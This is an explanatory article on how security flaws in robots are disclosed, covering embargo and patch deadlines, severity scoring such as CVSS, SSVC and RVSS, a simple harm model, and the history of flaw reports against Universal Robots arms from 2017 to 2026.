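# How dangerous vulnerabilities in AI-controlled robots are disclosed: embargoes, patch deadlines and escalation when people could be hurt

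## How vulnerability disclosure works, and what changes when the product can move

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a manufacturer privately about a security flaw in its product, then agreeing when and how to tell the public. Such a flaw, or vulnerability, lets someone make the product do what its owner has not allowed. The practice developed for ordinary software, where an attacker usually steals data or stops a service. Robots run software too, and many connect to company networks, phones and their manufacturers' servers. An attacker who gets into one may be able to move a machine heavy enough to kill, or to interfere with the functions that keep it away from people.

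Custom and published policies govern most of the process, supported by two international standards. ISO/IEC 29147:2018 covers how a manufacturer deals with outsiders: how it receives reports and publishes warnings, and what its disclosure policy should contain. ISO/IEC 30111:2019 covers the work inside the company, from investigating a report to releasing a fix. Neither sets a deadline for publishing the details of a vulnerability. The people who find vulnerabilities and the organisations that pass on their reports set most of those deadlines.

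### One report, from discovery to installation

Suppose a security researcher finds that a warehouse robot obeys movement commands from anyone on the same network. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), which proposes a protocol for disclosure cases with several parties, describes such a discovery as dividing the world into people who know about the vulnerability and people who don't. Those who know then keep asking what they should do and who else needs to be told, until no further action is needed and nobody else needs to know.

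The researcher, or finder, reports the problem to the manufacturer. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies advise manufacturers to respond within a set time, such as two to three business days. They also advise keeping these reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident.

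If the manufacturer doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and manufacturers and publishes the result. CERT/CC, a unit of Carnegie Mellon University, has done this for decades. CISA does it for products that matter to critical infrastructure, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* lists industrial control systems, connected devices, medical devices and AI among them, categories that include many robots. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory help CISA by checking that a report is new, opening a case and putting the two sides in touch, according to *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026). Since 17 September 2026, reports to CISA have gone through the agency's own platform, VINCE-NT. It replaced a CERT/CC system that CISA had used since 2020, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with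 More Automation* (Poireault, 2026).

The manufacturer's engineers next have to confirm the report by reproducing the problem. They also judge how urgent it is, often with CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10, or SSVC, a decision tree that sorts vulnerabilities by how quickly to act. CISA and its partners warn against assuming that customers have followed the manufacturer's security advice, so the maker of the warehouse robot could not dismiss the report by pointing out that its manual tells buyers to isolate the network.

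The manufacturer then fixes the flaw, usually by updating the firmware, the software built into the robot. While engineers write the update, the manufacturer can offer a mitigation, a step such as switching off a wireless connection that lowers the risk without removing the flaw. It is good practice to let the finder test the fix before release.

The vulnerability also needs a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue that security teams use. Many manufacturers are authorized to issue numbers for their own products. If the manufacturer is not authorized or declines to issue one, CERT/CC assigns the number in cases it coordinates, under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. CISA acts as an issuer of last resort.

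The next step is the advisory, a public notice that names the affected products, describes the danger and explains what owners should do. The manufacturer, the finder and the coordinator may each publish one. Some manufacturers prefer to fix the flaw silently, leaving it out of the release notes. CISA and its partners oppose this, citing CERT/CC's observation that owners are far less likely to install a fix nobody has described to them.

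The owner, or whoever runs the robot on the owner's behalf, installs the patch. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, which adapts its phases from ISO/IEC 30111, puts installation after the public notice. CISA's process instead gives affected users time to apply mitigations before the agency publishes. The order matters a good deal for a machine that somebody has to switch off and update by hand, though hardly at all for a web browser that updates itself overnight.

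### Embargo, disclosure deadline and patch deadline

The terms "embargo", "disclosure deadline" and "patch deadline" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. An embargo is the period in which those who know of a vulnerability keep its details secret. A disclosure deadline is the date on which somebody will publish the details whether or not a fix exists. A patch deadline is the date by which the manufacturer should release a fix, or an operator should install it.

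The warehouse robot can serve as an example again, with invented dates. The finder reports the flaw on 1 March under a 90-day policy, so the disclosure deadline is 30 May. The manufacturer releases new firmware on 20 April, and the two sides agree to publish on 4 May. The embargo therefore lasts 64 days and ends before the disclosure deadline. A warehouse whose own rules allow 14 days for urgent updates has until 18 May to install the firmware. Until it does, its robots remain vulnerable to a flaw that anyone can now read about.

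An embargo depends on goodwill unless the parties have signed an agreement. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* calls it a courtesy to the manufacturer, which can ask for more time but cannot insist on it. CERT/CC suggests extending the embargo for a cooperative company with a reasonable explanation, but sees no need to wait indefinitely for one that makes no progress. An embargo can also end early if a participant leaks the details or someone else finds the same flaw. Once there is evidence that attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, CERT/CC considers the embargo moot and wants any available advice published immediately.

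CISA and its partners point out that a long embargo does not necessarily protect anyone, because attackers may find the flaw themselves in the meantime. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of companies involved, which matters for robots because they commonly contain motors, controllers and software from several suppliers.

A disclosure deadline gives the manufacturer a reason to hurry but doesn't require the owner to do anything. Patch deadlines apply to the owner. Governments and companies set them for the systems they run, and they have become very short. *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the US government cut a federal patching window to three days in June 2026. Such a limit doesn't affect how long a finder keeps quiet about an unfixed flaw.

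### The usual periods in software

In *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC puts the normal range for publication at 45 to 90 days and recommends that both sides treat a published period as the start of a negotiation. CERT/CC's own period is 45 days, with exceptions for serious threats and for fixes that are hard to make. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company TrendAI, acquires vulnerabilities from finders and reports them to manufacturers. Its *Disclosure Policy* gives a manufacturer 120 days if it responds. If the manufacturer cannot be reached, the programme may publish the findings fifteen business days after the first attempt at contact.

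Two well-known policies changed in November 2026. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had allowed 90 days for a flaw to be fixed and another 30 for users to install the fix. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team would now publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed, and would shorten that period in two steps. Three days later, Anthropic, an AI company whose models now find many vulnerabilities, cut its own 90-day period by at least half in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

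| Organisation | Period in early December 2026 | Announced change | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days from the first report | None | Probably sooner, case by case |
| Google Project Zero, according to Silvanovich | 90 days from the report to the manufacturer | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | Google's separate 7-day policy |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days for a manufacturer that responds | None | 30 days for a critical flaw after a faulty patch; no general rule |
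| Anthropic | 90 days | For reports from 1 January 2027: 30 days if severity is high or critical, 45 days otherwise | 7 days |

Project Zero's change gives some companies more time before the details are published and others less. Under the older rule, which Project Zero's *90+30 policy* illustrates with examples, if a company released its fix on day 47, the details were published on day 77. That company now has until day 90. A company that released its fix on day 83 used to have until day 113, so it has lost 23 days.

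Both organisations give AI as the reason. Silvanovich argues that language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out an attack from a released patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic says it is seeing more cases of someone else rediscovering a flaw it has already reported.

Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the disclosure date. Silvanovich holds that it should not, because severity influences only how much damage follows, not whether attackers will discover the flaw. Anthropic gives the worst flaws the shortest period. Under Silvanovich's approach, a flaw that could crush someone's hand would get the same 90 days as one that exposes a password. Silvanovich's premise seems right, but expected harm depends on the damage as well as the chance of discovery. Even so, greater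 damage doesn't settle the matter in favour of an earlier date, because it makes it worse both to leave owners unwarned and to publish before they have any protection.

### What a robot adds

Robots have safety functions designed to prevent injury. The most familiar is the emergency stop. Others stop an arm when someone opens a gate or crosses a light beam, or limit its speed while a technician works beside it.

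How much an attacker can interfere with these safety functions depends on their design. Traditionally, pressing the red emergency stop button opens a pair of electrical circuits, and a safety relay cuts power to the motors. No software is involved, so a network command cannot cancel the stop. Many newer industrial robots also have a safety controller, a separate processor that enforces limits on speed, force and position. These limits are stored as settings, and someone able to change them could make a working controller enforce the wrong limits. On some cheaper robots, the stop is only a command to the software that drives the wheels or legs, so an attacker who controls that software can make it ignore the command.

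A robot can injure someone even when its safety functions are intact. An arm can move unexpectedly while staying within its permitted speed. Stopping is not always safe either. An industrial arm has brakes to hold it in place, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on whoever is next to it.

Ordinary severity scores capture physical danger poorly. The CVSS base score rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which are properties of data and systems. Version 4.0 lets assessors record danger to people, but outside the base score that most advisories print. Two flaws can therefore have the same base score even if only one of them could seriously injure someone.

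Many factory robots have no internet connection, which blocks both remote attackers and automatic updates. A technician has to install the new firmware on each machine in person, usually during a planned stop in production. An owner who bought the robot through an installer years ago may never see the advisory.

Even after receiving the firmware update, the owner may not be able to restart work immediately. ISO 10218:2025 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including its tool, fences and controls, which a specialist firm called the integrator usually puts together. The 2025 edition, the first revision since 2011, added security requirements, but they apply only where a cyberattack could create a safety hazard. The standard sets no disclosure deadline and does not cover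 household machines such as robot mowers.

Part 2 also requires the integrator to validate the safety functions, which means showing by tests and other checks that they protect people in that installation. New firmware changes what the integrator validated. If an update affects only the wireless module, a short check may be enough. If it alters the safety controller or how the arm brakes, the owner may need to have stops, gates and speed limits validated again before anyone goes back to work beside the robot.

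A security update could make a robot physically unsafe if it lengthens the robot's stopping time and nobody measures that time again. Under ISO 13855, a related standard on where to put protective equipment, designers place a light curtain (a row of beams that stops the machine when someone interrupts one) far enough away that the arm halts before a walking person can reach it. They assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If new firmware lengthens the stop by a tenth of a second, the curtain has to stand 16 centimetres further out.

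Software disclosure policies allow some extra time for slow repairs. Anthropic will agree a separate timetable for flaws in systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and Silvanovich writes that Project Zero will still grant rare exceptions, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. A dangerous vulnerability in a factory robot could therefore qualify for Anthropic's shortest period because it is severe and for a longer one because it is hard to fix. Robot makers also have their own periods. Silvanovich also urges manufacturers to plan for protection that needs no patch, which is often the quickest help available for robots. For example, an owner can disconnect a robot from the network on the day the advisory appears, although a warehouse robot that takes its orders over that network will then stop working.

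## The 45-day rule and its exceptions for serious threats and hard fixes

CERT/CC announced its 45-day rule in October 2000. Menke reported in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* that, from around 20 November, the centre would make every new vulnerability public within 45 days, even if the manufacturer had no patch or workaround. It would make exceptions if attackers were already exploiting a flaw, if the threat was serious, or if the repair meant changing an established standard. It would not distribute the details of exploits, the working attacks that finders sometimes send with their reports.

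The rule has hardly changed since. In its formal policy, CERT/CC still allows a different date for threats "of an especially serious (or trivial) nature", but doesn't specify whether that date is earlier or later. In the answers to common questions below the policy, it writes that an especially serious threat, or evidence of exploitation, will probably shorten the period, and that "hard changes", such as revisions to standards or to the core components of an operating system, will lengthen it.

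CERT/CC keeps 45 days as its general deadline because it considers even that tough for a large company and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also says that announcing flaws needlessly may not serve public safety when there is no evidence of exploitation. But it is unwilling to wait for every fix, because in its experience finders who see no responsible route to publication feel they have to go public themselves to force the manufacturer to act.

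CISA also uses a 45-day period, but only for manufacturers that don't respond or won't set a reasonable timetable. It may publish as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact them, while manufacturers that cooperate face no fixed date. CISA cannot order a robot maker to produce a fix, so much of the pressure it can apply comes from the prospect of publication.

CISA lists factors that may affect when it publishes, including the potential impact on public health and safety, whether an effective mitigation exists, and how long the manufacturer thinks customers will need to obtain, test and apply the patch. It doesn't state whether each factor leads to earlier or later publication, so a finder who reports that a robot could injure someone can't tell from the list which to expect.

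### A flaw that is both serious and hard to fix

CERT/CC's exception for serious threats calls for a shorter disclosure period, and its exception for hard changes calls for a longer one. Both can apply to the same flaw. For example, a welding arm's safety controller might accept new speed limits from any computer on the factory network. This flaw is serious because the arm could strike a technician at a speed the controller should have prevented. It may also be very hard to fix. If other companies' equipment sends those limits in a shared format with no place for a password, the arm's manufacturer can't add one alone. The companies have to agree on a new format, and integrators then have to validate the safety functions at each site. The policy doesn't rank the two exceptions, so CERT/CC has to decide according to what it calls the best interests of the community overall.

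The *"Early Stage" Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Template* (2016) calls for "both due haste and due care" with any product whose failure can directly harm people. A quick fix can save lives, but one that has not been properly tested can put people at risk in a new way. The template came from a working group of manufacturers, officials and security researchers convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and much of their discussion concerned cars and medical devices.

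The group gave several reasons why such fixes take longer. Companies often design and operate safety-critical equipment over decades. Cheap, low-power components limit what an update can change, and the machine may have strict regulatory requirements and no IT staff. The group concluded that any hard deadline "may both be too long and too short" for a safe repair. This describes the welding arm well, since 45 days is a long time to leave a technician beside it but probably not enough to replace a shared format.

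The group's sample policy for an invented company therefore sets no number of days before publication. The company promises to answer within two business days and to send an expected timetable once it has assessed the report. The finder agrees not to disclose the flaw until a mutually agreed period ends. If the two sides disagree, the company may bring in CERT/CC, the US industrial control systems response team or the relevant regulator. The group thought that the Food and Drug Administration, for example, might be best placed to judge what a flaw in an implanted device means for patients and how to warn them. Escalating in this way adds expertise about physical harm but does not set the length of the embargo.

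Without a fixed date, a manufacturer can take as long as it likes. The group recognized this drawback, asking what would happen if a fix took five years, and warned that some researchers would refuse to take part if they expected a company to sit on their findings. That worry is realistic for robots. Unitree, a Chinese maker of walking robots, indicated in 2025 that one fix might take years, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the security group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!).

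I Am The Cavalry, a group of researchers concerned with public safety, adopted the NTIA passage about hard deadlines in 2019. The group adds that fixing a flaw can make people less safe overall if the fix makes a useful product late, expensive or unavailable. For instance, a factory that shuts down its palletizing robot for two months may have to send people back to lifting heavy boxes.

### Whether danger favours earlier publication

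A small illustrative model with invented numbers helps separate these considerations. It covers only the choice between publishing the details when the fix is ready and publishing them earlier.

Suppose the manufacturer will release a fix at time T, and that every owner installs it immediately. While the flaw is secret, attackers who have found it independently exploit it h times a month. After publication the rate would rise to H if nobody protected their robots. A share m of owners do protect them, by applying a mitigation that works. Each exploitation causes an average harm of S. If t is the earlier publication date, the expected harm is:

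Waiting for the fix: S·h·T

Publishing early: S·[h·t + (1−m)·H·(T−t)]

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the extra harm from publishing early:

S·(T−t)·[(1−m)·H − h]

Both S and T−t are positive, so the result is negative only if the expression in square brackets is negative. Early publication therefore does less harm only if (1−m)·H is smaller than h, regardless of the severity of the injury, S.

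If h is 0.5 exploitations a month and H is 10, early publication is better only if more than 95% of owners apply the mitigation. With a fix due after six months, waiting leads to three exploitations. Publishing after 45 days (1.5 months) leads to about 23 if half the owners protect their robots, and to fewer than two if 98% do. These totals don't account for the severity of each exploitation, which could range from a damaged flower bed to a gardener's death.

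Real owners seldom come close to 95%. Verizon research, cited by CISA officials in a June 2026 CyberScoop article, found that in 2025 organizations fully remediated only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full repair had risen to 43 days. A mitigation can be much easier than a full repair, so the share for a well-publicized robot flaw might be higher. At 26%, though, early publication would help in the example only if attackers were already exploiting the secret flaw more than 7.4 times a month.

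CERT/CC's exception for active exploitation makes sense in this model because exploitation raises h. If attackers already use the flaw eight times a month (h = 8), early publication is better once more than 20% of owners respond. The independent rediscovery that worries Anthropic and Silvanovich has a similar but smaller effect. At h = 2, the share of owners who must respond falls from 95% to 80%.

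The security company VulnCheck found signs of exploitation on or before the day of CVE publication for 29% of the known exploited vulnerabilities it counted in 2025, according to an article on longform.social. For the other 71%, the first signs came later. This fits the assumption that publication attracts attackers, but defenders also start looking for attacks once they know about a flaw, so some earlier exploitation may have gone unnoticed. The figures also exclude flaws that nobody exploited.

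Severity could still matter indirectly, by changing what attackers and owners do. The NTIA working group suggested that the potential for injury deters some attackers and attracts others, such as ideological groups or criminals who expect a higher ransom. A warehouse manager who would ignore a leak of floor plans might well unplug a robot that could crush someone. If the danger raised m from 60% to 97%, early publication would become the better choice in the example. I Am The Cavalry's warning about lost benefits also applies, since the unplugged robot may have been doing a dangerous job. Still, the effect on owners is the best argument for CERT/CC's shorter period for serious threats, provided owners hear about the danger and can do something practical about it.

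The date of the fix is also fixed in the model, although the main purpose of a disclosure deadline is to bring it forward. If a manufacturer with no deadline would take 12 months, the original rates give six expected exploitations. If the company instead meets a 45-day deadline, the expected number falls below one. If it finishes a month late and half the owners apply the mitigation, the number is 5.75, almost as many as with no deadline. A deadline is therefore most useful when it is set for the earliest date the manufacturer can meet, which is probably later than day 45 for a robot whose safety functions need validating again.

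### Faster fixes, and warnings that leave out the details

The case for speed is much stronger for the fix. Each month that the manufacturer takes off T prevents S·h of harm. The cost of assigning more engineers doesn't depend on S, so severity doesn't cancel in this comparison. If h is 0.5 and each damaged garden is given an illustrative value of $10,000, a month saved is worth $5,000. If each exploitation instead causes a severe injury valued at $5 million, a month saved is worth $2.5 million, which would justify taking a whole team off other work.

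The extra money can pay for an engineer to start on the problem today or for a test robot over the weekend, but it is a poor reason to skip validating the safety functions.

The criteria for the three-day US federal patch deadline don't include the risk of injury. The Record reported four criteria: whether the vulnerable system is exposed to the public internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control they would gain. The deadline applies to a flaw that meets three of them. A flaw that could cause an isolated laboratory robot to break a technician's arm might meet only one.

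A coordinator can also publish in stages, first naming the robot, describing the danger and recommending a mitigation while withholding how the attack works. In the model, this warning leads to a rate of exploitation, W, that should be lower than H. Giving the warning early is worthwhile if (1−m)·W is less than h. In the example, just over half the owners have to respond if W is 1 a month, but about 17% is enough if W is 0.6.

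Owners can protect themselves from some robot flaws without knowing the technical details. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413*, an advisory about a remote-access flaw in Yarbo's robot mowers, recommends blocking the vulnerable service at the firewall, putting the machine on a separate network and watching for unexpected outgoing connections. The first two measures could have been simplified to taking the mower off the internet, which owners would have understood without knowing what the flaw was. CERT/CC can also privately share information before publication with trusted parties who can contribute to a solution, often including critical infrastructure sites it believes to be at risk. This could work for an industrial arm with forty known customers, but not for mowers in thousands of private gardens.

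Even a short warning helps attackers somewhat. Attackers who see advice to switch off Bluetooth know which part of the robot to examine, and with AI tools they may now find the flaw within days. Advice to disconnect the robot from every network reveals less, but owners who follow it may be unable to use the robot. A limited warning can therefore allow more time for a fix, though probably less than it would have a few years ago.

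### How assessors score danger to people

CERT/CC does not define "especially serious" by a score. But manufacturers and security teams rely heavily on scores to decide which reports to handle first, so a scoring system that leaves out injury can lead them to handle a dangerous robot flaw too late.

CVSS 3.1 adds two numbers to produce its base score. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable system, the calculation is:

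Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1−C)·(1−I)·(1−A)]

The first line measures how easily an attacker can use the flaw. Attacks over the internet, for example, get a higher value than attacks that require touching the machine. In the second line, C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is worth 0.56 if the loss is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. The assessor adds the two results, caps the sum at 10 and rounds up to one decimal place. An attacker who makes a robot move has violated its integrity, but I is 0.56 whether the false command moves a camera or a 200-kilogram arm.

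SecurityWeek reported that FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, presented the safety values in version 4.0 as a key enhancement for industrial and connected devices. Under that version's specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, assessors rate the vulnerable system separately from any "subsequent system" that an attack also affects, and the second category includes human safety.

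Two additional fields deal with safety explicitly:

- An organization that uses the product can set a "Safety" value in the environmental metrics, which adapt the score to its own circumstances. The value applies if exploitation could predictably injure someone. In CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, which lays out this part of the calculation, it puts the flaw in the highest of three levels for effects on subsequent systems.
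- The manufacturer can mark safety as "present" or "negligible" in the supplemental metrics, which don't change the score. CERT/CC's *Safety* defines "present" using the categories of IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics. It covers marginal, critical and catastrophic consequences alike.

Few people will see either value. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where many security teams look up scores, assesses only the base metrics, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics*. NVD also warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk" and leaves environmental scoring to users. That is reasonable for a factory with a security department, because the factory knows whether people work next to the robot, but the owner of a robot lawn mower is unlikely to calculate a score.

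SSVC includes a direct question about harm to people. In the version CISA (2022) uses, an analyst considers whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. The analyst then combines two judgements: how far essential services depend on the product, and how an attack would affect public well-being. There are four possible outcomes. Track and Track* mean fixing the flaw within normal update times, Attend means fixing it sooner, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible.

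The well-being answer can be minimal, material or irreversible. Material harm includes injury to users, new occupational hazards and reduced safety margins in a machine. Physical harm counts as irreversible if multiple deaths are likely or the machine is likely to be lost or destroyed. Under a literal reading, an attack that kills one technician is material, while one that destroys the robot is irreversible. An analyst could decide otherwise, because CISA calls its examples suggestive, but the examples are a poor fit for machines that usually endanger one person at a time.

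A flaw can reach Act in CISA's table only if attackers are already exploiting it, no matter how severe the possible injury. A difficult repair doesn't change the outcome either, although CISA advises analysts to record whether a fix requires exceptional downtime or whether regulation may prevent its use.

Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018) proposed a more direct solution, the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*. RVSS extends CVSS 3.0 by adding 1.2 × H inside the brackets of the impact formula, where H is the physical hazard: 0 if there is none or it is unknown, 0.15 for danger to the surroundings and 0.35 for danger to people. If a robot could hurt someone, the score rises by up to 2.7 points. RVSS also distinguishes robots in public places from those in restricted areas, and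 raises the score as a reported flaw gets older, to penalize manufacturers that leave it unfixed.

The team tried it on four flaws. The score for one in a telepresence robot rose from 8.8 under CVSS to 10, while one in a Universal Robots industrial arm stayed at 10. The score for a flaw in a small educational robot fell from 9.1 to 7.7, mainly because the team judged that an attacker would usually need physical access. The fourth flaw was in robot middleware, the software that passes messages between a robot's components, and its score rose from 0 to 5.9. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021), an academic survey, describes that change as particularly interesting because CVSS had given the flaw no severity.

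Four cases scored by the system's own designers are thin evidence, and the first version was inconsistent. For a flaw reported between one and three years ago, Mayoral Vilches and colleagues give an age factor of 1.2 in the text, 1.3 in their specification and 1.1 in a worked example. Their central point, that the score can reflect danger to people only if the formula includes a term for it, holds up better.

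### The published scores for Unitree and Yarbo

The scores for two recent sets of robot flaws depend heavily on decisions unrelated to injury. All scores below use CVSS 3.1. The last column adds the RVSS value for danger to people and changes nothing else.

| Flaw | Assessor | Score | Privileges required | Loss of availability | With danger to people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree, takeover via Bluetooth | AHA! | 7.3 | Low | None | 10.0 |
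| Yarbo, hidden remote access | AHA! | 7.2 | High | High | 9.9 |
| The same Yarbo flaw | NVD | 9.8 | None | High | 10.0 |
| Yarbo, login details shared by all users | CISA | 9.8 | None | High | 10.0 |
| Yarbo, missing access checks on its servers | CISA | 8.1 | Low | None | 10.0 |

The Unitree flaw's score of 7.3 is odd even by CVSS's own rules. AHA! wrote that an attacker could take complete control of the robot, which presumably includes switching it off, yet rated the loss of availability as "none". A rating of "high" would have raised the score to 8.0. AHA! also called its rating for privileges somewhat misleading, because a related flaw made the login easy to bypass. It warned that compromised robots could endanger the lives and health of operators and bystanders, but only in the accompanying text, which a security team that sorts its work by score would not see.

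AHA! scored Yarbo's hidden remote access at 7.2 and NVD scored it at 9.8 because they disagreed about the privileges an attacker needs. AHA! treated the need for a valid username and password as a high requirement, though it noted that another flaw supplied them. NVD decided a week after publication that the attacker needed no privileges, according to the change history in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026). The higher score does not reflect any greater danger from the mower's blades. AHA!'s advisory discusses control of the machine and theft of its data, but not injury.

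CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) scores two different flaws from AHA!'s, so its 9.8 doesn't correct AHA!'s 7.2. CISA warned that attackers might be able to send operational commands to the robot fleet, but it didn't mention what a mower might do to someone nearby. Its CVSS 4.0 ratings give "none" for every effect on subsequent systems, the category that includes human safety. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-10557* lists the resulting score for the shared login details as 9.3. That score is still critical, but it reflects control of Yarbo's computers and would be the same for a fleet of networked thermostats.

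Every flaw in the RVSS column scores 9.9 or 10, so a manufacturer can see the danger but can't use the scores to decide which flaw to fix first. This is partly because the formula has only one value for danger to people, covering everything from a bruised ankle to a death.

SSVC could separate them if somebody answered its question about well-being. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the public record for the Unitree flaw, CISA noted that a demonstration was public and that attackers could not automate the attack but would gain total control. It gave no value for well-being. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) shows the same three answers for Yarbo's hidden remote access and also has no value for well-being. If neither robot supports an essential service, CISA's table puts a flaw with those answers in Track* when the potential harm is material and in Attend, which means owners should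 fix the robot sooner than usual, when the harm is irreversible.

CISA recorded no exploitation of the shared login details in Yarbo's app, but noted that an attack could be automated. If the potential harm is material and no essential service depends on the mowers, the flaw is rated Track, the least urgent outcome, despite its CVSS score of 9.8.

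## Industrial robot arms: from unanswered reports to a coordinated patch, 2017 to 2026

Between 2017 and 2026, several groups of security researchers reported flaws in robot arms made by the Danish company Universal Robots. In 2017 and 2020, researchers published flaws that the company had not fixed. In 2026, the company released a patch, worked with CISA on the disclosure and thanked the finder. A separate 2020 case involved a weakness that many manufacturers shared and that no single patch could remove.

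Universal Robots makes collaborative robots, or cobots, which work beside people, often with no fence in between. People's safety therefore depends heavily on limits to the arm's speed, force and reach. The integrator sets these limits for each site in PolyScope, the robot's control software.

### IOActive's findings on several robot makers

The security company IOActive reported flaws to several robot makers in January 2017. On 1 March, IOActive (2017) published a general paper, *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, warning that attackers could in extreme cases seriously hurt people near a hacked robot. Its researchers, Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa, had found nearly 50 security problems in products from six companies. They released working demonstrations on 22 August, as Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot* reported.

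The details stayed secret for 203 to 233 days, depending on when in January IOActive contacted the manufacturers. That is more than twice Project Zero's 90-day deadline. IOActive considered it ample time for the companies to fix the flaws and tell their customers.

Rethink Robotics appeared to have fixed the main problems in February 2017, although Cerrudo and Apa had not tested the new version. IOActive wrote that Universal Robots had fixed none of the problems in its May 2017 software. Douglas Peterson, a general manager at Universal Robots, told Dark Reading that the company knew of the report, monitored potential vulnerabilities and put its products through rigorous safety certification. He gave no date for a fix. Safety certification deals mainly with faults and accidents, so citing it only partly answered researchers who had changed the safety settings on purpose.

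IOActive's August post explained the attack on Universal Robots' arms in enough detail to help a skilled attacker, while owners still had no patch. Cerrudo and Apa knew of no real attacks on robots, so they could not cite active exploitation to justify publishing. IOActive hoped the post would push the industry to improve, but it had little visible effect on Universal Robots over the following year.

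The US government's centre for industrial security, now part of CISA, issued an advisory on two flaws in the same arms about 18 months after IOActive first contacted the manufacturers. AusCERT's *Universal Robots announce critical vulnerabilities in their controllers* (2018) dates the advisory to 10 July 2018. A team from the Italian university Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro had reported both flaws, but the advisory credited Cerrudo and Apa with first disclosing the more serious one, which had a CVSS score of 9.8.

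CISA's *Universal Robots Robot Controllers* lists only mitigations. Universal Robots advised owners to keep untrusted people away from the controls, put the robot behind a firewall and connect it to a network only if the application required it. The notice describes the danger only as an attacker running code on the device, so a factory manager could read it without learning that the arm might move unexpectedly.

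The same Italian team had a better experience with ABB, a Swiss-Swedish maker of larger industrial robots. *Rogue Robots*, the team's 2017 report, singles out ABB for readily welcoming suggestions and starting work on a response plan. Stefano Zanero of Politecnico di Milano told Dark Reading that ABB had issued a patch promptly. He thought that makers of traditional industrial robots responded faster than cobot makers because an interruption can cost a factory tens of thousands of dollars a minute. If he is right, ABB acted quickly more to avoid lost production than to prevent injuries.

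### Alias Robotics and its 90-day deadline

Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells security products and advice for robots, approached Universal Robots in 2019 with further flaws. Universal Robots representatives had said the company had applied security patches, but Alias tested a UR3 arm and found several of the older flaws still there. In *Industrial robot ransomware*, Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) described three attempts to get the company to act. They emailed reports on selected flaws, then applied for a CVE number for one of the new flaws, and in December 2019 presented the problem publicly at an industry conference in Stuttgart, with the company's representatives in the audience.

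At the conference they demonstrated ransomware, software that locks a machine until its owner pays, on a UR3. They withheld its code and the details of the undisclosed flaws it used. According to Alias, the company's representatives replied that the robot "is designed to be open" and that the ransomware only disabled features. They also said they knew of no security issues that affected safety.

Alias Robotics is the main source for these exchanges, and its descriptions vary a little. The ransomware paper says Alias had received no formal answer intended to start a discussion. In a later blog post, Alias described "non-assertive answers" to its emails, so the company it emailed seems to have replied without committing to anything.

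Alias also had a deadline. In December 2019, Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* that new robot flaws be published 90 days after first contacting the manufacturer, unless the finder specified otherwise. They modelled the policy closely on that of Google's Project Zero. Although they argued that robot flaws could injure or kill people, they chose the same period that Project Zero used for ordinary software.

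Anyone can read the database for free. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues created it because a search for "robot" in the CVE catalogue returned only 43 entries, often with too little information to reproduce the problem. They wanted entries to specify the affected version and, where possible, include a simulated software environment for testing. A simulation lets integrators test without a spare robot, but it could also help attackers who don't have access to one.

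The first edition listed 61 vulnerabilities for ABB and five for Universal Robots. These counts depend on how closely researchers have examined each company's products, so they are a poor guide to whose robots are safer. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues added that ABB had not fully addressed several of its flaws. The company responded to one by emphasizing the risk to users without changing the product. Zanero's praise for ABB may therefore apply only to the flaws his team reported.

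Alias announced that the 90 days it had given Universal Robots ended on 31 March 2020 without any security update. That period would have started on 1 January, although Alias had contacted the company in 2019 and its policy counts from first contact. Universal Robots therefore had somewhat more time than the policy required. But Alias published its first batch on 30 March, a day before its announced deadline.

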